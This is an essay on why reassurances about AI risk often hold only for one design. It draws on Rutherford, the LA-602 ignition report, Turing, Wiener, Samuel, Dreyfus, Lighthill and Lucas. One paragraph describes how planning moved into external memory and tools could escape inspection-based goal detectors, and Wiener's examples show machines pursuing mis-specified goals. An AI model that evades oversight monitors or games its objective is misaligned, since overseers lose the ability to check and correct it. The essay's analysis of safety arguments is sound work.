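# Dismissals of AI risk that hold for only one kind of machine

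## What it means for a reassurance to depend on one kind of machine

A risk dismissal is an argument that some danger cannot arise, or that people can safely ignore it. Many dismissals of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have rested on claims about the machines of their day, such as how people programmed them, how they learned, and what hardware they ran on. These claims were often correct, but engineers kept changing the machines, and an argument about one design does not automatically apply to the next. The same thing happened in nuclear physics in the 1930s, in a case simpler than most of those in AI.

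### Rutherford and the proton beam

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester about a quarter of a century's work on turning one element into another. The newest results came from his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had split lithium nuclei the year before with a beam of protons, the positively charged nuclei of hydrogen. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces a passage from the next day's report in *The Times* of London. According to the newspaper, Rutherford granted that a single collision could yield far more energy than the proton brought to it, but said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He said that anyone who hoped for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was "talking moonshine".

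Rutherford's "in this way" meant by firing protons, and the figures support him. *Lord Rutherford's Work*, a newspaper profile of August 1932, put the accelerating voltage at 120,000 volts and the energy from each split atom at about a hundred times what the incoming particle carried. But most protons never reach a nucleus, because it is very small, its positive charge repels them, and they use up their energy on the electrons in the target. Rutherford told the same newspaper writer that each gain took "millions of particles". Even at one hit per million protons, the most favourable reading of that phrase, a hundredfold gain on each hit means the beam consumes ten thousand times the energy it releases.

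The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London. According to a reader's comment on *Advent calendar #23*, which draws on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard was waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row in late 1933, thinking about neutrons, when the idea of a chain reaction came to him. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in February 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it and it can enter without being accelerated. If some element released energy and two more neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two would set off two further reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would have been about 2.4 × 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's reasoning assumed that the experimenter had to supply every projectile, but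 in Szilard's scheme the experimenter supplies only the first and the reaction produces the rest.

Szilard had a mechanism but knew of no material that would make it work. The US Department of Energy's history of the atomic bomb dates the discovery of fission to 1938–1939. In Berlin at the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had exposed to neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, more than ten times the yield from lithium, and experiments in 1939 showed that it also frees two or three neutrons. Everything Rutherford had said about proton beams remained true, and no power station has ever run on one, but fission did not need a proton beam.

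The qualification "in this way" was easily lost, though. By the end of the passage in *The Times*, the subject is already the transformation of atoms in general. The account in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), dropped the qualification altogether and described hopes of power from transmutation as "the merest moonshine", a few lines after predicting that the neutron would prove a very powerful weapon of research. The remark was cabled to New Zealand, where it appeared in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) under the words "A theory exploded" and in the Stratford Evening Post's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) under "Scientists' hopes blasted". Rutherford himself seems to have been more careful. In a broadcast reported that November by the Hokitika Guardian (1933), he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes".

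The historian John Jenkin argues, in a paper summarised in *Advent calendar #23*, that Rutherford knew neutrons might open a route to nuclear energy and deliberately played the prospect down because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes Rutherford as understanding the energy in the nucleus and dreading its early release. His motive is hard to establish now. Whatever he privately believed, the newspapers gave the public a statement about all of atomic physics that was based on a calculation about one apparatus.

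An earlier belief at the same laboratory had done more practical harm. Walton (1982) explained in *Recollections of Nuclear Physics in the Early Nineteen Thirties* that physicists knew the electrical barrier around a nucleus was some millions of volts high and assumed a particle would have to climb over it. In 1928 George Gamow and others used the new wave mechanics to show that particles can leak through such a barrier, and Cockcroft saw that protons of a few hundred thousand volts should therefore get in. Lithium in fact splits at less than 20,000 volts. Walton thought that the experiment had been feasible more than a decade earlier but that no reputable physicist would have risked trying it.

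### A bound meant to cover every bomb

During the Second World War, physicists building the atomic bomb had to consider whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility and, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, took it to Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the case against it in Los Alamos report LA-602.

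They compared how fast heated air would produce energy with how fast it would lose it. Hot nitrogen nuclei produce energy when they collide and fuse. Hot electrons radiate energy, which escapes because air is transparent. A fire can spread only if production outruns loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that the nuclei reacted whenever they met, that each reaction gave 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. Loss still exceeded production. According to the abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, the result holds "whatever the temperature to which a section of the atmosphere may be heated".

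That phrase marks the difference from Rutherford, whose calculation was based on one device and was made irrelevant by another. The LA-602 calculation was based on the properties of the air. A bomb of any design can ignite the air only by heating it, so a bound that holds at every temperature also holds for bombs that nobody has invented yet.

The argument still rested on some assumptions. The margin between energy loss and production shrank as the temperature rose, and at temperatures equivalent to about ten million electronvolts it was uncomfortably small. There the three physicists did rely on a fact about bombs. To reach the danger zone, a weapon would have to heat a sphere of air some 57 metres in radius, which was far beyond anything then under consideration. They added that in so large a volume the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.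 They had analysed only a simple advancing front of fire, and admitted that a more complicated kind of burning might conceivably sustain itself. They had also addressed only whether the reaction would keep spreading. They noted that one that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination, and they called for more work.

In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory confirmed that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the air or the oceans. They also calculated that an ocean with twenty times its real concentration of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) could detonate, given a bomb of 20 million megatons. Their paper thus shows which facts the reassurance depends on and how much they would have to change for it to fail.

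Good physicists can leave something important out of a model even when the stakes are high. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, which yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. Their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

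### Substrate and scope premise

The substrate of a claim is the implementation the claim assumes. For Rutherford's claim, it was a beam of charged particles from an accelerator. For a claim about AI, it may be the system's architecture (the arrangement of its computations), its training method, its hardware or the way people use it. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, similarly defines the word as the environment in which a system is implemented. The post borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who illustrated it with a cash register. The register adds numbers by a particular method, in base ten, and with particular gears. The substrate includes the method and the gears, and someone could change both and still have a machine that adds.

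A substrate-specific reassurance is a reason for calm that holds only while a particular implementation is in use. To get from there to calm in general, one needs a second premise, which speakers tend to leave out:

1. No machine of type A can do X.
2. Every machine that will matter is of type A.
3. Therefore no machine that will matter can do X.

The second line is the scope premise, which makes the argument valid. Without it, the first line implies only that if some machine ever does X, it will not be of type A. That is not reassuring, and it can even help someone work out how to achieve X. Szilard used it this way when he reasoned that if charged projectiles could not release more energy than they consumed, he should look for one without a charge.

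The slip is easy to make because, as long as every existing machine is of type A, "no machine of type A can do X" and "no machine can do X" predict the same observations, and people repeat the shorter sentence. Safety researchers can make the same slip in their own work. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* identifies a scope premise, called "fixity of structure", in research that tries to make AI safe by inspecting its internal mechanisms. The premise is that as systems grow more capable, their structure will stay stable enough for today's inspection methods to remain useful.

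Philosophers use "substrate" in a different sense when they ask whether a mind, or consciousness, requires biological matter or could exist in silicon. Their question is about what a system is or feels, whereas assessing a dismissal of AI risk means asking what a system can do, and whether the reasons given for thinking it can't would still hold after a redesign. Someone could believe that no computer will ever have a mind and still worry about what computers might do. Most of the relevant changes of substrate are also from one computer program to another.

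### The machines that the arguments assumed

Five terms cover most of the designs at issue.

Symbolic AI consists of explicit symbols and rules that people write. A symbolic medical program might contain a rule that a certain fever and blood count together suggest a certain infection. The program applies its rules step by step, and a programmer can read them. It lacks any knowledge the programmers leave out, unless it can derive that knowledge from what they included.

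A neural network is made of simple connected units instead of such rules. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its error, and slightly adjusting every connection strength to reduce that error, many millions of times. People choose the architecture and the data, but training sets the connection strengths, which determine what the network does. Nobody writes these strengths or can easily interpret them.

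The transformer is a neural network architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, calculates how much each piece of a text should draw on each of the other pieces available to it, so the network can directly use a name near the beginning of a page when it processes a pronoun near the end. Most language models are transformers. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

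Part of that further training is often reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A network that learns to predict text learns from what people have written, but under reinforcement learning it can arrive at behaviour that nobody demonstrated, if that behaviour scores well.

Two systems can share an architecture and differ in almost everything else. People often treat evidence that one trained transformer does not do X as proof that no transformer can, which is a much broader claim.

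### Five grounds for saying that a machine cannot

People have defended the premise "no machine of type A can do X" in at least five ways, and each defense fails under a different kind of change.

The strongest basis for a reassurance is a theorem about a class of machines, such as the 1969 proofs about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. A correct proof holds for every machine that meets its definitions, including ones nobody has built. But adding one layer of units, or allowing one more pass over the data, can produce a machine that the theorem doesn't cover. The LA-602 bound was broad because it depended on properties of the atmosphere, which bomb designers could not alter.

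People much more often generalise from the machines seen so far, reasoning that because no program has ever done X, programs do not do X. This is ordinary induction, and it is often good evidence about next year's version of the same design. Its weakness is that the sample includes only what people have tried, and a strong consensus affects what they try. Before 1932 physicists had no record of protons splitting lithium at low voltage, largely because, as Walton recalled, trying it would have damaged a physicist's reputation.

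A resource estimate concedes that X is possible but holds that it takes too much energy, money, data or time. Rutherford's dismissal is an example. Such an estimate can fail without any new design if the resources become easier to obtain. It can also fail suddenly, even if its arithmetic is correct, when someone finds a route it left out that avoids the step that requires so much.

A reassurance may also depend on a missing component. For example, X may require lasting memory or a means of acting on the world, which the machine lacks. Engineers can learn from such an argument which part to add, and they may be able to add it without changing the machine itself. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* describes how this could undermine a safety measure. Suppose that researchers build reliable detectors for goals and plans inside a language model. Developers then connect the unchanged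 model to outside memory and software tools, and part of the planning takes place in that memory, which the detectors do not cover.

Finally, a claim may depend on how the machine was trained. One such claim is that a network trained only to predict text has never been rewarded for pursuing an aim. Changes to training are the hardest to see from outside, because developers can add a stage of reinforcement learning while keeping the same architecture, hardware and product name. The claim then no longer describes how the network is trained.

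Real arguments mix these. Rutherford's cost estimate also leaned on a generalisation about which projectiles were worth considering.

### What the scope premise does to a probability

A simple formula shows how much a reassurance can owe to its scope premise. Let D be the danger, and let S mean that the assumed design stays in use over the period in question. Then

P(D) = P(D|S)P(S) + P(D|not S)P(not S).

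In an invented example, an expert shows that the probability of the danger if the present design stays, P(D|S), is 1%. The probability if the design changes, P(D|not S), is 30%, and the chance of a change is 40%. The total risk is then 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.006 + 0.12 = 0.126, or 12.6%. The expert's figure can be exactly right even though the total risk is more than twelve times as large. About 95% of that total comes from the possibility of a different design, which the expert did not study. Reducing the present design's risk to zero would lower the total only to 12%.

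The period matters as well. Even if the chance of a change of design in any one year is only 5%, again an invented figure, the chance of at least one change over ten years is about 40%.

The form of the equation comes from Ord and colleagues, who used it for a related problem in which the condition is that the argument is sound. In their example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given such a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. Castle Bravo was a failure of this type because the calculation was wrong about the bomb it described, whereas Rutherford's calculation was right about his own apparatus. An assessor has to allow for both a flawed argument and a change of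 design, because rechecking the argument does not address the second.

The formula can also lower the estimate, because a new design may be safer than the old one. If the risk after a change were 0.2% instead of 30%, the total in the example would drop to about 0.7%, below the expert's figure. Ord and colleagues address the same point about flawed arguments, and answer that nearly any alternative to an extremely low probability is higher. That reply works well for an estimate of one in a billion but less well for 1%. So anyone who cites a change of design as a reason for alarm has to give some grounds for thinking the next design would be worse.

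*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI risk with the warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, concedes that such numbers for AI would be rough and contested, and that assessors would have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgements. It argues that risk managers commonly work with such material and have no alternative when they cannot avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair defence of using the formula, but it does not support any particular figure. The formula is useful mainly because anyone who uses it to reach "1%" must also state a value for P(S).

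Several independent arguments are better than one, which Ord and colleagues illustrate with a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The first argument was that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. If that was wrong, the second held that the black holes would be unable to lose their electric charge, which would let astronomical evidence rule out the danger. If that was wrong too, the third held that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The benefit of having several arguments depends on their failing separately, however, and three reassurances about AI that all assume the same architecture could all fail at once if that architecture is replaced.

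### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

A long list of failed dismissals doesn't show that dismissals are usually wrong, because it leaves out how many dismissals there were in total. Twenty failures would be a rate of 80% out of 25 dismissals, but 1% out of 2,000. Failures are also easier to find because they make good stories, while a dismissal that held, about a machine that never did the thing in question, tends to leave nothing to write about. LA-602 is remembered mainly because the danger it ruled out, a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, was so spectacular.

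Dismissals are hard to count even when the sources are available. Rutherford's remark could count as one dismissal or as one for every newspaper that printed it. It was correct in the version that said "by these processes" but wrong in the version that reached New Zealand, so the verdict depends on which version is counted. Many claims about AI also have no date by which they could be proved wrong, so anyone collecting them has to decide how to treat those that are still unresolved.

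For the gravest dangers, the bias can run in the opposite direction. Ord and colleagues describe a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in the safety argument for another particle accelerator, at Brookhaven in the United States. The argument counted the Earth's long survival as evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless. But observers exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see the same evidence even if collisions had destroyed many other planets. Similarly, if a dismissal proved wrong and everybody died as a result, no one would be left to record the mistake.

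Researchers can estimate a failure rate when they know the total number of cases. To judge how often scientific arguments contain serious flaws, Ord and colleagues used retractions in MEDLINE, a database that lists biomedical papers whether or not they are sound. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, and a statistical correction for uneven scrutiny raised it to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. No comparable database exists for dismissals of risk, but a single well-documented case can still show how a particular argument failed and which of its premises did not hold.

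## Arguments from hand-written programs, 1950 to 1992

For the first four decades of electronic computing, people wrote nearly every important program line by line. Most early arguments about what machines could never do took this for granted. The best known dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

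Lovelace's remark was a fair account of any program her contemporaries could have written. But the limit she described is what people know how to order, and her remark doesn't imply that this will stay fixed. If somebody worked out how to order a machine to learn, the machine would still be following orders, yet its behaviour could be new to everyone, including the person who gave the orders.

### Turing on small machines

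In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered Lovelace's remark and eight other objections to the idea that a digital computer could think. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had seen no evidence of a machine that originates things but had not ruled one out. Turing added that digital computers are universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and the right program, they can imitate any machine that moves in steps between distinct states. The Analytical Engine was universal in this sense, so if any such machine can originate something, a big and fast enough Analytical Engine could too.

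Universality means that replacing brass wheels with valves, or valves with silicon chips, changes a computer's speed and storage but not what it can calculate in principle. Today's neural networks run on digital computers. Early arguments about "computers" that later failed usually did so because computers became faster or programs were produced in a new way, not because someone invented a new type of machine.

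Some critics restated Lovelace's point as the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing answered that machines surprised him often, and that the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Although he had put everything into the program himself, he defied anyone to study its replies and predict the next one.

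Of Turing's replies, the one to what he called arguments from various disabilities applies most widely. In these arguments, a critic accepts what machines have done so far but insists that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Critics seldom gave reasons, and he suspected that they were unconsciously generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds that they are ugly, that each serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, and that each has few behaviours, and concludes that machines are like that by nature.

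Turing thought the sample far too small. He compared the reasoning to that of English children, most of whom conclude that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He also attributed many of machines' supposed disabilities to a lack of storage. A wheel that clicks between three positions has three states. Each binary digit doubles the number of possible states, so the Manchester machine, which stored about 165,000 binary digits, had 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with about 50,000 decimal digits. Until shortly before 1950, a store of even a thousand binary digits had been very rare. Machines did lack variety, but because their memories were small, and engineers were already enlarging them. Turing had seen the same reasoning fail a few years earlier, when people who were told what digital computers could do, but not how they worked, refused to believe it.

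Alan Turing argued that one alleged limitation of machines, that they cannot make mistakes, rests on a confusion between two kinds of error. Errors of functioning happen when a part breaks, while errors of conclusion happen when a machine in perfect order prints something false. Any machine that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion.

This removes one bad reason for saying that no machine can do X, but it does not show that a machine can, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments on the positive side. The critics' generalisation also described the programs of the next thirty years quite well, since most did one job and failed at similar ones. Turing doubted that writing programs by hand would be enough. He guessed that playing the imitation game well would take about a billion binary digits of storage, and he produced about a thousand digits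 of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote, and he proposed writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He expected that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

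Ten years later, two scientists argued in the journal *Science* over Lovelace's maxim, this time in relation to the dangers of machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People inferred from this belief that humans could always intervene in a machine's operation, and so dismissed the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener answered that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, but newer ones also handled communication and some thinking, so the old assumptions could not be carried over to them.

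Wiener's main evidence came from programs that play checkers. The simplest kind of game program rates each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished, when the understanding would no longer help.

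Wiener wrote that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before anyone thinks to stop it. If a learning machine practises for nuclear war on a war game whose scoring differs from what the country really wants, it may achieve a winning score while the country is destroyed.

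Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or lesser ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. It will do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

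These claims depend on explicit programming to different degrees. Samuel meant his claim that machines have no will to apply to every machine, however it is built. It does not answer Wiener's point, because the bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will. On a weak reading, the maxim about what comes out means that a machine's output follows from its program, its data and any random numbers it uses. That is true of every digital computer, but it doesn't help anyone predict the output. On a strong reading, the maxim means that the programmer chose the behaviour or at least foresaw it, which is plausible only where a person wrote the rules that produce it. The claims about intentions and instructions depend entirely on explicit programming, because they require a programmer who specified the goal and the procedure.

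Samuel's own program already gave reason to doubt the claim about instructions. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up measured features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. As Samuel had explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he supplied 38 features, and the program chose which 16 to use and set the sign and size of their weights. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move by comparing its score for a position with the score it got from looking further ahead. A second copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha won. The program could learn to play better than Samuel within 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He could not have given it instructions for playing that well, because he did not know how to himself, and he wrote that he had tried and failed to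 define some of the ideas expert players use.

The experiments also produced behaviour that nobody had intended, even though every part of the computer was working. In early versions, the program compared scores it had computed with different sets of weights, and the weights began to swing back and forth.

The claim about intentions held up much better. Samuel did not let the program change the term for piece advantage, which defined its task. He noted that if the experimenter reversed the term's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at losing its pieces. The goal was Samuel's, as he later told Wiener. But the example also shows the danger in Wiener's bottle factory, since a learning machine with a mistaken goal gets better at pursuing it. Both men saw that the machine would work toward whatever goal it was given, and Samuel found this reassuring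 because he assumed that the programmer would get the goal right.

Wiener also overreached when he wrote that such programs "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. Samuel could print out his program's weights, reset them by hand and switch the computer off. Wiener's argument concerned faster machines with more at stake, but he had no evidence about them and no example of a learning machine that had done harm.

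Samuel's reply allowed that neural networks might be an exception, a reservation that people who repeated his maxim tended to drop. He argued that nobody would know the connections inside a network that had learned from reward and punishment, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. The largest networks of the time were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, so he saw no threat yet, but he wrote that practical machines of this type would call for a much closer look than either he or Wiener had given them. Samuel thus limited his own argument to exclude such machines, which include the agents that developers now train by reinforcement learning.

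The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions follow from the data and program that people feed into it. In March 1981 Samuel commented on a 1952 paper by Wiener, who had then been calm about computers because they were so much bulkier and simpler than brains, and had written that they threatened people only as an embodiment of human stupidity. Samuel (1981) observed that computers had since become far more complex and had lost much of this inferiority, "but the conclusion is still valid". He called Wiener's later fears an almost paranoid obsession and largely unjustified. Samuel's view was reasonable for the machines of 1981, but he kept Wiener's 1952 conclusion after conceding that most of the original support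 for it had gone.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that machines would become very intelligent, a different claim from Samuel's that they could not have purposes of their own. He first attacked AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to Brey (2001), RAND released it over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the AI pioneers whose work it criticised most. The report began with Simon's 1957 forecasts, including one that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly on easy cases and then stalled. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he reviewed, had not had even the easy early successes. American agencies had spent about 16 million dollars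 on machine translation without getting a usable translator. In 1960, the chess program that Newell and Simon had written with their colleague J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

Dreyfus explained the stall by comparing how people and programs play chess. A program "counts out" possibilities one by one, and their number grows too fast for it to get far. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move. A player in one of their transcripts began by noticing that a rook was undefended, and only then started to calculate. Dreyfus called this first step "zeroing in". He argued that the rest of the board, at the fringe of the player's awareness, made one area look promising without any fast, unconscious counting. He thought that people, unlike programs, could also tell the essential features of a problem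 from the accidental ones and leave an ambiguity open until the context settled it.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, thought the hand-written programs rested on the assumption that all thinking breaks down into discrete, definite operations. He divided it into four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information. The epistemological assumption is that people can put all knowledge into such rules. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which means the same in any situation.

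His example of betting on horses shows why he thought the last two were false. A program can weigh a horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list every fact that might matter. A program that tries to check them all will never finish, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. This was a real weakness of symbolic AI, whose programs had no good way to pick out the facts and rules relevant to a new situation.

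Dreyfus's pessimism about chess did not hold up even against symbolic programs. He had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. By the time the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert published a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Dreyfus had lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by counting out some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had conceded that his objection was only practical for a finite game like chess, and faster hardware removed it. His account of human players, who zero in on promising moves instead of counting out the alternatives, has aged better. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a trained neural network to pick out promising moves. It beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions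 per second. It is unclear whether the network zeroes in as a person does, but it does not have to count everything out.

Dreyfus limited his claims to digital computers, at least in places. In his 1965 report, he placed riddles, translation from context and the recognition of distorted patterns beyond any digital program. He wrote that progress on them "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that Dreyfus used "computers" throughout his 1972 book to mean digital machines. The alchemy analogy in the report's title also confines the failure to one approach. Dreyfus wrote that alchemists failed to turn lead into gold because they worked at the wrong level, and that physicists later succeeded by working on the nucleus.

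By 1992 Dreyfus was willing to say that another level had been found for AI as well. In a paper with his brother Stuart, he praised connectionism, the neural network approach, for its freedom from the "atomistic and rationalist assumptions" of conventional AI. The brothers wrote that programmers no longer needed a theory of a skill, only an algorithm that let the computer acquire it. But he titled his 1992 book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, and he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of their bodies and needs. At least one later critic, Sharkey, thought Dreyfus had given neural networks too much credit.

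But the networks he praised were running on ordinary digital computers. In 1965 he had inferred from the failures of hand-written rules that digital machines could not do the job, but a digital machine could also simulate a network that learns without such rules. He had mistaken an objection to one way of programming for an objection to the hardware. Anyone reassured by it in 1965 would have been watching for a new kind of computer rather than for the change in software that came.

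### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, a review it had commissioned from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill judged the field's results disappointing and gave one general cause, the same rapid growth that Dreyfus had described in chess. As a program stores more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows explosively, so a method that works on a toy problem fails on a real one. He thought some programs did well because people had built in a good deal of knowledge about the particular problem. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards.

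Suppose a chess player always has 30 legal moves. Looking n moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one, means considering 30ⁿ final positions.

| Moves ahead | Final positions in a full search | With the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 10 | about 590 trillion | about 49 million |
| 20 | about 3.5 × 10²⁹ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

At a million positions a second, a full search ten moves deep in chess takes almost 19 years. Checkers is simpler, but Samuel calculated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

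The last column of the table shows the effect of a better algorithm, alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that move A leads to an even position, then finds that move B allows a reply that loses a piece. It can drop B without examining the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A. Alpha-beta pruning always yields a move as good as the one a full search would choose. If the program tries the best moves first, the number of positions to examine falls from 30ⁿ to about 2 × 30ⁿᐟ², and the search ten moves deep takes 49 seconds. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), reported that pruning let his program look much further ahead, though it still could not beat masters.

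Pruning delays the explosion without ending it, as the bottom row shows, and in that sense Lighthill was right. No foreseeable computer will search chess exhaustively, and a symbolic program that tried every combination of its rules was bound to fail once it had enough of them. But the count applies only to exhaustive search. Chess masters face the same 30ⁿ positions and play well after considering fewer than a hundred, so good play cannot require visiting them all. If a program learned to consider only three moves at each turn, it would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, final positions to score at a depth of ten. It would sometimes miss the best move, as people do. Lighthill's argument gave a reason to expect little from search without good guidance. To extend it to machines in general, he would have needed a reason to think that guidance must always come from people, and by 1973 Samuel's program was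 already finding some of its guidance itself.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas offered an apparent proof that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The theorem applies to any formal system F, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, that is strong enough for arithmetic and never contradicts itself. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, it would also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. So F does not prove G, and G is true. Lucas argued that any machine working by fixed rules corresponds to some such F, and that a person can see that its G is true although the machine cannot prove it.

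Turing had answered this argument before Lucas published it, using a similar result of his own. For any digital computer that answers yes-or-no questions, there is a question about a closely related machine that it must either get wrong or never answer. Turing accepted that each machine has this limit, but replied that nobody had proved human minds are free of similar limits. He added that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all of them, since another machine may answer the question the first could not. He also thought people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in a machine's failures.

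That last reply matters because the theorem applies only to a system that never contradicts itself. A machine that guesses, learns from experience and takes back some of its guesses will assert some false things, which Turing called errors of conclusion. Its program is still a fixed set of rules, but its assertions need not be consistent, and if they are not, the theorem does not limit which truths it may come to assert. Turing had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine which people expect to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Lucas replied that human errors are slips, which people correct when they notice them, but a program can also correct slips.

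The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found a gap in this kind of argument in 1960. A person knows that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a mind or a large program. A person can prove that if F is consistent then G is true, but F can prove that too.

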